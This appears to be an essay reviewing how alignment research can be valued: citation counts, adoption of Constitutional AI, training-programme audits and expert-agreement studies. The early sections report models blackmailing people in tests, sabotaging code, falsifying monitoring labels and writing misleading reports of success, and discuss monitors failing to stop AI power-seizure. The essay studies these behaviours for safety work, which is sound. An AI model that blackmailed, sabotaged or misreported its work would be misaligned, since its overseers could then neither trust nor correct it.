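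It is harder to check whether findings from present models will hold for stronger ones. Each new generation provides a partial test, and at least one of these tests has gone badly. Nearly all of Anthropic's alignment training for Claude 4 used RLHF on ordinary chats. This had been enough for models that people mostly talked to, but not for models that used software tools and acted on their own. Kutasov and colleagues think this gap largely explains the blackmail. Someone who had judged the older training by its results in chatbots would have overestimated how well it would work for agents.

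The newer methods have done better so far. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people in up to 96% of trials, while every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the methods in the table, because Anthropic improved other parts of its training over the same period. Case studies Anthropic published in July 2026 also describe new problems, in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used for monitoring AI.

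Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence of how their methods scale, and that the methods may work less well on more capable models. A commenter on tsvibt's post went further, saying that, as far as they knew, nobody at Anthropic had a substantial scientific theory that would justify great confidence in extending any of its techniques to future models. Without such a theory, researchers have to extrapolate from one generation of models to the next.

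Extrapolation is particularly risky if many methods stop working at the same point. *Returning to ARC* discusses monitoring AI systems, or changing their training, to stop them from seizing power. Even optimists about these techniques typically expect them to break down eventually, when people can no longer recognise malicious behaviour even when it is pointed out. Nobody knows when that will happen, and the post suggests that the failures are likely to be highly correlated. Suppose ten methods each have a 50% chance of working on some future system. If their chances are independent, the chance that all ten will fail is less than one in a thousand. If they all depend on people recognising bad behaviour, it could be as high as one in two. Ten successes on present models would then be much weaker evidence than they seem.

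Researchers disagree even about how well present models behave. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for colleagues at Anthropic, considers most of them pretty well aligned. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* disagrees, reporting that AI agents sometimes write accounts of their work that convince a reviewer they have succeeded when they have not, occasionally even when the reviewer had been told to look for that exact kind of cheating. Evaluating present models therefore also takes a good deal of judgement, and some of the evidence comes from the models themselves.

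Results on present models are still useful. They can show that a method fails, and it would take a special reason to expect a method that fails on today's models to work on stronger ones. They can also distinguish narrow fixes from broader ones, as the audit did. They are least useful for estimating how much a success will eventually be worth, and its share of the field's value can't be determined without that estimate.

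### Newcomers and unpopular ideas

Ruby concludes that people who joined the field early tend to keep their standing. There was less to read at the time, so it was easier to become known. The field has since grown too fast for anyone to read everything, so readers fall back on familiar names. Someone who does equally good work now may find it much harder to get noticed.

The calculation itself gives early arrivals no advantage. Even if C starts with all the weight, A, B and C still end up at 0.45, 0.42 and 0.13. An early lead lasts only if it influences the votes, for example because people read, and therefore praise, researchers they have already heard of.

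Suppose a newcomer, D, joins the three. If nobody reads D's work, D's final weight is zero, however good the work is. If A, B and C each give D 5% of their esteem, D ends up with slightly under 5% of the total weight. D's own opinions don't affect this, because the established researchers decide how much attention to give D. The gap in standing between D and the others can therefore be much wider than the gap in the quality of their work.

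*EigenKarma trust at scale* proposes a system that would show people whom their trusted contacts trust. It predicts that if everyone adopted the system, many users would gather round charismatic leaders, but argues that users who are good at deciding whom to trust would cut their links to such groups. That would protect those users only if they could recognise good work without relying on its reputation, which is the hard part in alignment.

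The other consequence is that people with unpopular ideas have no way to prove them. Ruby compares this with aviation, where an unknown inventor could convince sceptics by building a machine that flew. Someone with a new theory of alignment has to persuade people, and has less reason to try anything very different, because even a correct idea might never convince them. tsvibt makes a similar complaint about money and jobs, arguing that the most important problems tend to be the hardest for outsiders to understand, so people who work on them get less funding, mentorship and collaboration.

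Experiments on present models are a partial exception. A newcomer who finds a better training dataset can publish the test results, and a sceptic with access to the model can repeat the tests, whether or not the newcomer is well known. A theorist whose ideas concern systems that do not exist yet has no comparable evidence to show. Funders who respond to the lack of ground truth by favouring measurable results will therefore make it easier for unknown experimenters to be recognised and harder for unknown theorists. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much we can learn about stronger systems by measuring today's.

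## What citations, paper counts and adoption show

Funders who want measurable results can count a researcher's papers and citations, check which methods companies have adopted, or ask where a training programme's alumni now work. None of these proxies measures the outcome that matters, which would be an advanced AI system turning out safe partly because of somebody's work.

### Counting papers

The number of safety papers depends on how a safety paper is defined, and definitions differ enormously. A database from 2020 covers research motivated by the safety of transformative AI, and includes about 360 papers published from 2016 to 2020 by organisations with that focus. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which includes anything commonly linked to AI safety or security, puts the total for 2018 to 2023 at about 45,000.

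*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a more recent count, used a language model to read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted between 2019 and 2026. It reports that 2,328 were safety papers, and that their share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

The ranking in this count depends on the rule for assigning credit. If each paper is credited only to the organisation that led it, MATS is first with 48 papers, ahead of the Canadian institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. If every author's affiliation counts, Google DeepMind is first with 107, followed by OpenAI with 74 and Anthropic with 51. For example, a paper led by a MATS fellow with a DeepMind mentor as co-author counts only for MATS under the first rule, but for both organisations under the second.

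Output does not look very concentrated under the first rule, since the top three organisations led only about 6% of the papers. In 2026, 150 of 954 safety papers had a traceable link to the safety organisations or funders on the compilers' list. Most of the growth is coming from researchers elsewhere. These counts don't measure value, so the other 804 papers could be worth more or less than the 150.

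Publishing a lot is also different from being influential. In the neighbouring field of AI bias research, *Whose fairness?* (2026) compared eleven countries and found no significant correlation between the number of papers and the median number of citations. British researchers had 70 papers and American researchers had 389, but the British median was higher.

### What a citation records

A citation shows that another author mentioned a paper, whether to build on it, disagree with it or list it as background. It doesn't show that anyone checked the result. In a pilot study for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), coders found no independent verification in any of the alignment papers they examined.

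Citations carry some information. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) compared the citations of machine-learning papers with the authors' own rankings of their submissions. At least one author had ranked the paper first for 17 of the 22 submissions that later received more than 150 citations. A paper with several authors has several chances of being ranked first, which inflates that figure. But 4.18% of the high-ranked submissions received more than 100 citations, about three times the proportion among low-ranked ones, so the authors, who knew the work best, agreed to some extent with the people who later cited it.

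In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared safety research from five AI companies and six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, using the open index OpenAlex and the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. They then used keywords and a language model, in that order, to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, a category that includes bias, privacy and policy as well as alignment. They divided each paper's citations among institutions according to where its authors worked, so if two of a paper's four authors were at OpenAI, OpenAI got half the citations.

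Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety work than any of the universities, although the universities together had published more safety papers (438 against the companies' 255, after the same adjustment). The figures for all generative AI research show how large the differences are:

| | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six universities together | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |
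| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |

An omission from the data suggests that OpenAI's average of 278 citations per paper comes mostly from a handful of papers rather than from all of them doing well. Strauss and colleagues note that they seem to have missed OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations. Adding it would raise OpenAI's total to about 30,700, and that one paper would account for 42% of it.

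### How concentrated the citations are

Strauss and colleagues do not report what share of citations goes to the top 1% or 10% of safety papers, and nobody appears to have published that figure for alignment research.

It is possible to work out something similar from a smaller study. *Global trends and governance insights in AI safety* reports 3,971 citations in all and a *g-index* of 46. The g-index is the largest number *g* for which the *g* most-cited papers have at least *g*² citations between them:

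$$\sum_{k=1}^{g} c_k \ge g^2$$

where *c*<sub>k</sub> is the number of citations of the *k*th most-cited paper. The top 46 papers therefore have at least 46² = 2,116 citations. The top 47 must have fewer than 47² = 2,209, or the index would be 47. So 46 papers hold between 53% and 56% of all the citations. This is a clear sign of concentration, but the index fixes a number of papers and not a percentage, so it can't be set beside figures such as the one in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), where the top 20% of papers using AI across the sciences receive about 80% of the citations.

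A top share would also depend heavily on which papers count as safety research, because a few borderline papers can have more citations than everything else. One researcher complained that the 2020 database included a paper by Dan Hendrycks but left out another from the same year with four times the citations. The omitted paper would have topped the 2019 list by a wide margin. The main difference was that the included paper had co-authors at DeepMind. One of the compilers replied that on reflection neither paper really belonged, because people would have written them even without concern about transformative AI.

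Older work on citation patterns has the same difficulty. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) found eight groups of papers that cite one another heavily, 15,197 papers in all. In the interpretability groups, a 2014 paper on a method for visualising what happens inside image-recognition networks had more than twice as many citations as the next most cited paper. Citations in interpretability would look much less concentrated if that paper were classed as computer vision rather than safety.

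Co-authorship is another way to look for a dominant few. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences to map who had written together. They then found the shortest chains of co-authors connecting safety researchers with ethics researchers. Of these chains, 58% passed through the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people.

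Most of that figure comes from the general shape of the network. When Roytburg and Miller kept the network intact but randomly shuffled who counted as a safety or ethics researcher, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the chains. When they kept each author's number of co-authors but randomised who they were, the figure was 38.3%. Much of the apparent concentration therefore exists because some people have many co-authors. The head of a large laboratory who signs every paper would be one of them, regardless of what they contributed. The study also leaves out preprints, which many alignment researchers rely on.

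### Research that the counts leave out

AI companies don't publish all of their safety research. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects differing accounts from current and former staff. Calvin French-Owen wrote in July 2025 that most of OpenAI's safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said OpenAI publishes most of its research on existential risk, but acknowledged that colleagues might find publishing harder than he does. Steven Adler, a former employee, recalled pushback on several such projects. French-Owen and Gao may both be right, because French-Owen was describing safety work in general, which he said mostly addressed practical problems such as hate speech and self-harm.

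The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind holds back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Researchers at Anthropic said they decide case by case whether to publish, and lean toward publishing.

Many of the likely reasons for not publishing are mundane. Writing a paper takes time, some findings would help attackers, and many improvements seem too small to report. Commercial motives may also play a part, according to the post. For example, a company might not want to publish a safety method it considers too expensive to use. Former DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times that the company had become wary of papers that reflect badly on its Gemini models. If so, the missing papers are not a random sample, and the public record contains too few reports of failures.

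Secrecy can also distort the credit outsiders receive. Suppose a company finds a way to detect deception in its models and tells nobody, and a university team publishes the same method a year later. The team will get all the citations, even though its paper has no counterfactual value to that company. The paper may still have large counterfactual value to every other developer.

Even public work can be missing from the data. OpenAlex contained no Anthropic papers, so Strauss and colleagues collected them from the company's website. An earlier count of companies' safety papers used the companies' own lists and a keyword search of titles on arXiv, the main preprint server for AI. A reader who knew Google DeepMind's interpretability research found that the count had missed about half of it.

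Counting blog posts can reverse a trend. In the 2020 database, the number of technical papers from safety organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, but the combined number of papers and blog posts rose from 125 to 161. A typical post is a smaller piece of work than a paper, so it is not obvious which count is better.

Some topics barely appear in conference proceedings. Of the 2,328 conference papers, only nine were about control and five about model organisms. A funder who judged contributions by conference papers would conclude that researchers on these topics had contributed almost nothing.

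### Citations that lead to more citations

*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) attributes part of the unevenness in AI citations to the "Matthew effect", the tendency of highly cited papers to attract further citations. Suppose two equally good papers start with 10 and 5 citations by luck. If the next 300 citations are split in proportion to those counts, the papers end up with 210 and 105, and the gap between them grows from 5 to 105.

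Readers create this effect because they can see which papers are already famous. Language models that help write papers may also concentrate citations, but in a different way. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (August 2026), Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues tested which papers models cite when nothing indicates fame. They used the titles and abstracts of 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training one model on the outputs of another, but invented the authors' names, shuffled the years and hid the citation counts. Each prompt gave a model 30 of these papers, drawn at random, and asked for a short review or position piece citing at most ten.

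The table shows the share of all citations that went to the twelve most-cited papers, the top tenth:

| | All 120 prompts | The 53 prompts that experts also completed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| Eleven language models | 23.3–30.2% | 24.5–31.9% |
| Eight human experts | – | 18.9% |

Even if citations were chosen at random, the top tenth of papers would receive more than 10% of them, because the top tenth is by definition the twelve papers chosen most often. The models' citations were much more concentrated than random choice would produce. Depending on the model, between 2 and 20 papers received no citations, although each had come up about 30 times.

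Models from three companies tended to select largely the same papers, so even the best mixture of models left 55% of the excess concentration. The experts' combined choices looked random, which suggests that they had no strong shared ranking, though one person completed 41 of the 53 prompts. Because the experts only had to select papers while the models had to write something, Alemohammad and colleagues reran the models with selection alone, and the concentration remained.

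They also repeated the exercise with eight of the models, adding the model-written papers to the pool after each round. By the end, the original papers made up about 8% of the pool and received 15.6% of the citations. The models' preference had not changed in strength, but a smaller share of the pool matched it.

This result covers one narrow topic outside alignment, and the effect depended on the limit of ten. Without that limit, models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no detectable favouritism. The models may also have been recognising good work. But if many researchers let similar models choose their references, their citations will no longer be independent judgements, and a hundred citations will be weaker evidence of value than they used to be.

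### From Constitutional AI to Claude's constitution

Adoption should be better evidence of a method's usefulness than citations, because using a method takes more work than citing it and a bad method can make a product worse. Constitutional AI is a convenient example, since its history is public from the first paper to current use.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, all at Anthropic, wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. RLHF typically needs tens of thousands of human labels. They replaced the labels about harm with roughly ten principles in ordinary language, which they called a constitution, and trained the model in two stages:

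1. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer in the light of one of the principles, and rewrites it. The researchers then train the model on the rewritten answers.
2. A model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. These choices, together with human labels for helpfulness, train a second model to score answers, and reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to earn high scores.

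Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human labels for harmfulness.

Anthropic began training its Claude models with Constitutional AI in 2023. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, which replaces a short list of principles with a long document explaining the reasons behind the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Anthropic uses the new constitution at several stages of training, and Claude generates training material from it, including example conversations and rankings of possible answers. The rankings resemble the second stage of the original 2022 method, but Anthropic says its approach has "evolved significantly" since 2023.

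There is some outside evidence that the document plays a part in training. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how in late 2025 Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long text about its values that was not in the instructions the model receives at the start of a conversation. Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed that the company had used the text in training.

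Three years of use show that Anthropic considers the approach worth the resources it takes, but they are much weaker evidence that it is better than the alternatives. Anthropic developed the approach itself, so the people who understood it best were already on staff, and the company has a reason to be seen using its own safety research. Outsiders also do not know what else it tried.

Adoption also doesn't show who deserves the credit. The 2022 paper has 51 authors, and the move from bare principles to explanations came later. That move may matter a great deal, since Kutasov and colleagues' training examples worked much better when they included reasons. Someone tracing today's constitution back to the 2022 paper could easily credit the earlier team with the later improvement.

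Adoption by a competitor avoids some of these problems. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used "the constitutional AI approach" for tasks where no program can check the answer, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The model voted on answers, and the votes served as feedback for its training. DeepSeek had no obvious reason to promote Anthropic's research, so its choice is better evidence that the method is useful. DeepSeek reports that the method greatly improved the model's results in subjective evaluations. Bai and colleagues also hoped that AI feedback would help people supervise systems more capable than themselves, but DeepSeek's experience provides little evidence about that.

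University researchers have taken up the idea too. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, reproduced the process on Llama 3-8B, a small model, with a simpler algorithm in the second stage. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) describes several later methods in the same line of work, including one that infers a set of principles from people's preferences. Bai and colleagues therefore also gave other researchers something to build on, which a list of companies using the method would not show.

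Adoption is also an imperfect measure of value. Companies cannot use a theory about systems that do not exist yet, and they may reject a method that works but makes their models slower or more expensive. They may also adopt something harmful. Nearly every major developer has used RLHF, but researchers still disagree about whether it has made the world safer.

### What training programmes know about their alumni

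Funders of training programmes usually look at how many participants go on to work in the field. At least $70 million had gone into such programmes by 2026, when an evaluation specialist new to AI safety audited 17 of them, including MATS and BlueDot Impact. The specialist used AI to gather the programmes' published claims, then checked each figure by hand.

| What the programme had published | Programmes out of 17 |
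|---|---|
| A comparison group, such as rejected applicants | 0 |
| Measures of success chosen before a cohort started | 0 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats alongside its headline figure | 2 |

Without a comparison group, nobody can separate what a programme did for its participants from how well it chose them. Suppose a programme admits the best 20 of 200 applicants and 16 of them find jobs in AI safety. The programme can truthfully advertise a placement rate of 80%, but if 14 of those 16 would have found such jobs anyway, it made the difference for two people.

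MATS was among the more open programmes. In its alumni survey, which 46% of alumni answered, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. The auditor thought people that motivated would probably have entered the field anyway. If employers would otherwise have hired equally good candidates, the programme has changed who works in the field without making it larger. None of the 17 programmes had published evidence on this.

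The auditor proposed comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out. The two groups should be similar, so a difference between them eighteen months later would probably be due to the programme. The organisers already have the application scores, and public sources often show where people work. Most cohorts are too small for one programme to do this alone (MATS had 60 participants and LASR Labs 12 to 16), so several programmes would have to pool their data.

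A representative of MATS replied that Coefficient Giving had investigated the programme's impact in detail several times but had never published the results. The representative added that MATS mainly tries to speed people up, and that its most important effects take 6 to 18 months to appear. In an earlier survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, and the founder of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, said the organisation would not exist without it. Other commenters answered that participants' own guesses are among the weakest kinds of evidence. A detailed investigation by the funder would be stronger evidence, but outsiders cannot assess it unless it is published.

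Some people replied that job placements were too narrow a measure, because programmes also screen candidates for employers and a few alumni start organisations that create jobs for others. Another programme, ML4Good, said that the audit had prompted it to publish its own impact assessment. That assessment had no comparison group either, but ML4Good hoped to include one for its next cohort.

Two commenters suggested that a few participants might account for most of a programme's impact. One, who had selected applicants for ML4Good, had the rough impression that a cohort of 15 is run mostly for the best three, who often have more impact than the other 12 combined. Comparing the 15th applicant with the 16th would provide no information about those three. The other commenter asked whether the proposed comparison would understate a programme's impact if one person in a cohort of 60 contributed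 about half of it. The auditor replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make the least difference to them.

That reply is right about the chance of getting a job, but the same conclusion does not follow for the value of the work. Suppose the best participant would have produced 950 units of value without the programme and produces 1,000 after it, while a participant near the cutoff produces 20 instead of 5. The programme adds 50 units to the best participant's output, an increase of only about 5%, and 15 units to the other's, which quadruples it. A study that recorded only who had a job in AI safety eighteen months later would find no effect on the best participant, who would have had one anyway.

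## How far experts agree about the value of research

Funders can count job placements, papers and citations, but these don't measure value directly. Saying that one person's work is worth 1,000 units and another's is worth 20 requires a judgement, and other researchers are the obvious people to ask. If they give similar answers, funders have some evidence to use even without knowing the true values. Otherwise, whether a few people seem to produce most of the value will depend on which researchers are asked.

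### Six researchers, fifteen documents

In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers to estimate the relative value of 15 documents. All six belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He thought highly of them and expected them to influence several million dollars of grants. The documents ranged from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's "The Mathematical Theory of Communication", which founded information theory.

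Each researcher used an app to compare documents two at a time, estimating how many times as valuable one was as the other. The app chose the pairs with a standard sorting algorithm, which prevented circular rankings (A over B, B over C and C over A), but the ratios still conflicted. Misha Yagudin rated document M as twice as valuable as L, L as 100 times as valuable as K, and K as twice as valuable as J. Those ratios imply that M is 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 times as valuable as J, but when he compared the two directly, he said 33.

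To get one number per document, Sempere gave a value of 1 to a paper from the middle of the list, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. For every other document, he found each chain of comparisons that led to this paper by going steadily up or steadily down, and multiplied the ratios along each chain. He then took the geometric mean of the results, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers. If three chains make a document 60, 20 and 25 times as valuable as the reference, its value is

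$$(60\times20\times25)^{1/3}\approx31$$

One huge ratio would dominate an ordinary average. The geometric mean treats "ten times as valuable" and "a tenth as valuable" as equal and opposite. For Yagudin's two routes from J to M, it gives √(400 × 33), or about 115. The same method combined the six researchers' answers.

The experts' rankings were fairly similar, with a few exceptions. Linch Zhang thought a forum question Zhang had written was pretty valuable, while Yagudin thought it was worth very little. Favouritism towards one's own work can't fully explain such differences, because Zhang rated another of Zhang's own pieces lower than most of the others did.

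The researchers disagreed much more about the size of the differences. Fin Moorhouse's values covered 5.1 orders of magnitude, so he rated his top document about 130,000 times as valuable as his bottom one. Gavin Leech's covered 12.6, a ratio of about four trillion. The average was 7.6, a ratio of about 40 million.

Because their ranges differ, two people can agree completely on a ranking and still disagree about how concentrated value is. Suppose Moorhouse and Leech had each spaced the 15 documents evenly on a logarithmic scale. With Moorhouse's range, each document would be worth 2.3 times as much as the next best, and the top document would have 57% of the total value. With Leech's range, each would be worth 7.9 times as much as the next best, and the top document would have 87%.

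One commenter doubted that such wide ranges were plausible, and pointed to an essay arguing that charities in the same field probably differ by less than a factor of five. Leech replied that 11 orders of magnitude was easy to reach. He guessed that a wiki stub had 100,000 times fewer readers than the book *Superintelligence*, concerned an issue more than 1,000 times less important, and contained 1,000 times fewer new points. Multiplying these gives a factor of 100 billion. This estimate is fragile, because if each guess is ten times too high, the result is a thousand times too high.

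The experiment is better evidence about the raters than about research. Sempere had picked documents that differed greatly, which made them easy to rank and guaranteed a wide range. The six raters unsurprisingly ranked Shannon's work above a forum comment, but this is little evidence of whether they could rank ten good alignment papers. They also spent only an hour or two on the task.

Some of the experts were unsure what "value" meant, and Sempere said that next time he would specify whether everyone should use counterfactual, Shapley or total value. The choice could matter a lot for Shannon's paper, because somebody else might soon have worked out the same theory, so two people with identical beliefs about history could give very different numbers. Zhang's more basic objection was that a document's counterfactual impact often depends on whether one specific thing happened, such as a funder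 making a better decision after reading it, and Zhang had very little intuition about that without thinking hard about each case.

Sempere had hoped that the combined ratings could serve as a best guess at the ground truth, and that forecasters could then predict how the group would rate new projects. After seeing the results, he wanted better ways of eliciting and combining judgements first. He also suspected that funders were just as inconsistent, though he had not tested any.

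### Inconsistency and disagreement

The geometric mean gives a chain of three judgements as much weight as one direct comparison, although errors build up along the chain. Ryan Carey suggested an alternative in a comment: place every document on a logarithmic scale, in the positions that best fit all the ratios a person gave. Jonas Moss, another commenter, later wrote a separate post about the statistics of such experiments. The natural model for them is

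$$\log_{10} r_{ij}=\theta_i-\theta_j+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

where *r*<sub>ij</sub> is how many times as valuable a person says document *i* is as document *j*, *θ* is the logarithm of each document's value in that person's view, and *ε* is random error. The best fit is the set of *θ*s that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. Adding the same number to every *θ* changes nothing, which is why one document has to serve as the reference.

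The model gives M about 62 times the value of J when applied to Yagudin's four answers alone, while the geometric mean gives 115 times. The model gives the direct comparison three quarters of the weight and the chain one quarter.

The model also estimates how large a person's errors are. Yagudin's four answers imply that a typical judgement was wrong by a factor of about 3.5. Leech tried hard to be consistent and mostly succeeded. But Sempere also gives an example in which the ratio between two documents was 10 by direct comparison and 50,000 through a chain of three comparisons, which would imply a typical error of a factor of about 70. Both estimates are very rough because each comes from a single loop of comparisons.

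Knowing the size of these errors would help explain why people's answers differ. Two researchers whose answers differ by a factor of ten may have the same opinion if each is usually wrong by a factor of ten, but they really do disagree if each is consistent to within a factor of two. Random errors also tend to widen the range of values, which makes research look more unequal than it is.

Leech suggested that the researchers discuss their largest differences and then rate the documents again, because one of them might know something the others had missed. Another commenter warned that evaluators who discuss their views can become more conservative, since they may give more weight to one another's criticisms than to praise.

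### Choosing between research proposals

A later experiment tried discussion among AI safety researchers. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) wanted to know whether AI models can judge research proposals, and first had to find out how well people agree about them.

They started from 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out what questions might have prompted them, and the team added some of its own. For each of the final 45 questions, the model wrote 80 new proposals, which the team reduced to three in several rounds of mostly automatic filtering. This left 135 proposals of 200 to 250 words each.

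Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience then judged the proposals. Each question went to four of them. They first worked alone, scoring every proposal from 1 to 5 and rating their confidence in their judgements on that question as weak, medium or strong. A 1 meant typical output from a language model, a 3 meant something a trainee researcher might suggest over lunch, and a 5 meant an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. The four then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements and revised its scores. They had about six minutes per proposal to work alone and four for discussion.

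Baig and colleagues measured agreement *between* the two pairs. If someone in the first pair preferred proposal A to proposal B, the researchers checked whether the people in the second pair did too. The second pair had taken no part in the first pair's discussion, so they could not have deferred to it. With ties excluded, random choices would agree 50% of the time.

| Judgements included | Agreement | Comparisons |
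|---|---|---|
| Before discussion, any confidence | 53% | 328 |
| Before discussion, strong confidence | 59% | 70 |
| After discussion, any confidence | 49% | 285 |
| After discussion, strong confidence | 68% | 58 |
| After discussion, strong confidence, scores at least 2 points apart | 83% | 18 |

Overall, the researchers agreed about as often as they would have by chance, and discussion did not help except in the roughly one-fifth of comparisons where someone still felt strongly confident afterwards. Averaging two partners' original scores did not have the same effect, so the conversations seem to have added something. But there were only 58 of these confident comparisons, and the true rate of agreement in them could easily be anywhere from the high fifties to the high seventies percent.

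The recordings of the discussions suggest why agreement was so low. An AI model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause:

- In 32% of cases, somebody had misread the proposal, did not know about earlier research, or found the text confusing, as their partner did.
- In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations.
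- In 21%, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and ease, or combined them differently.
- The rest had other causes, including uncertainty about how well a proposal answered the question.

More time and clearer writing would probably resolve many of the disagreements in the first group. Resolving disagreements about facts takes experiments, and some of these disagreements concern future AI systems that nobody can test yet. Disagreements in the third group might remain even if everyone knew all the facts.

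The proposals were also harder to tell apart than Sempere's documents. The same model wrote all of them, they all passed the same filters, and 72% of the scores were 2s or 3s. Experts would probably agree more about a typical pile of applications, which includes some that are obviously weak. But funders don't need much help with the weak ones, because their difficult decisions are about proposals that all look reasonable.

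### How selection raised the figure to 77%

The best-known number from this research is 77%, the estimated agreement among experienced researchers on the final test. This figure applies to 92 pairs of proposals that Baig and colleagues selected because they expected people to agree about them.

A pair qualified only if one researcher had strong confidence about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. This left 166 pairs, but many involved the same few proposals, and one proposal appeared in 40. The team therefore limited each proposal to ten pairs, which reduced the total to 92.

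Selecting pairs in this way makes sense for building a test, because a model can't be marked on questions that have no agreed answer. But the result is a poor guide to ordinary decisions. Most of the pairs matched proposals written for different questions, and fewer than 2% of all such comparisons made after discussion met the requirements for confidence and score difference. Where confidence was weak or medium, agreement was about 50%. Reviewers comparing ordinary pairs of funding applications will therefore agree less often than the reported 77%.

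Even for the selected pairs, the figure is uncertain. Often no single researcher outside the original pair had scored both proposals, so the team compared one person's score for the first with another person's score for the second. This probably lowers agreement a little, since some people are stricter than others. Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement when they used only the 50 pairs for which someone else had scored both. Other checks gave lower figures. Four proposals appear ten times each, and without them agreement is about 70%. One researcher also supplied roughly 40% of the preferred answers, so the test partly measures how far others share that person's taste.

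All of this concerns proposals. Judging a plan in ten minutes is a different task from judging what a researcher has achieved, because a good idea can fail in practice and an ordinary one can lead to a surprising result. A small trial by Baig and colleagues shows how difficult it is to judge plans. In December 2025 they used a model to generate 40 proposals, chose the best two, and entered them in a real selection round against proposals written by people. The selectors, who did not know that a model had written the two proposals, ranked one last and the other 37th out of 74.

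### AI models as judges

Baig and colleagues then gave the 92 pairs to 19 AI models, which had to predict the researcher's preference in each pair.

| Correct | Models |
|---|---|
| 58–60% | Claude Fable 5 (60), Kimi K3 (59), Grok 4.5 (58) |
| 54–56% | Gemini 3.5 Flash (56), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (56), Claude Haiku 4.5 (56), Claude Opus 4.8 (55), Claude Opus 4.5 (54) |
| 48–52% | Claude Sonnet 5 (52), Qwen3.7-Max (52), Claude Opus 5 (51), Muse Spark 1.1 (51), Claude Opus 4.7 (49), GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna (48 each) |
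| 41–46% | GLM 5.2 (46), Claude Opus 4.6 (45), Gemini 3.1 Pro (41) |

A model that guessed at random would usually score between 40% and 60% on a test of this length, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Only Fable 5 scored above chance, and only narrowly. With more time to reason, its score rose from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest. When the team asked the models for their own opinion instead of a prediction, Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62%, while Sonnet 5's fell from 52% to 46%.

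Both people and models had instructions to judge the ideas themselves and ignore how closely they answered the question, but the models often failed to do this. Fable 5 was right only 31% of the time when both proposals answered the same question, compared with 69% when they were written for different questions. Hiding the question improved the results of five leading models by 17 percentage points on average, though only 18 pairs answered the same question. Many models also changed their estimates when the two proposals swapped places.

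Newer models did not reliably score higher than older ones. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 51%, while Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, scored 56%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, so scores on this test do not simply rise with general ability.

AI judges therefore can't yet replace experts on this task, but the gap between 60% and 77% overstates their disadvantage. The researchers had discussed the proposals with a colleague before giving their final scores, while each model worked alone. Some of the answers counted as correct are also doubtful. For 16 of the 92 pairs, most of the other researchers disagreed with that answer, so a model could be marked wrong for siding with the majority. On ordinary pairs, where confidence was not strong, one researcher's opinion predicted another's no better than chance. A funder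 who replaced one of two reviewers with a model would therefore probably lose little agreement on those pairs.

### Ranking 105 research areas

Funders also have to decide which areas to support before receiving any proposals. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, which includes alignment and other subjects such as cybersecurity. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025.

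The respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area they knew, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first, on *importance*, was that solving the area's main problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage). The second, on *tractability*, was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's two average scores to get what they called its promise.

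| Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
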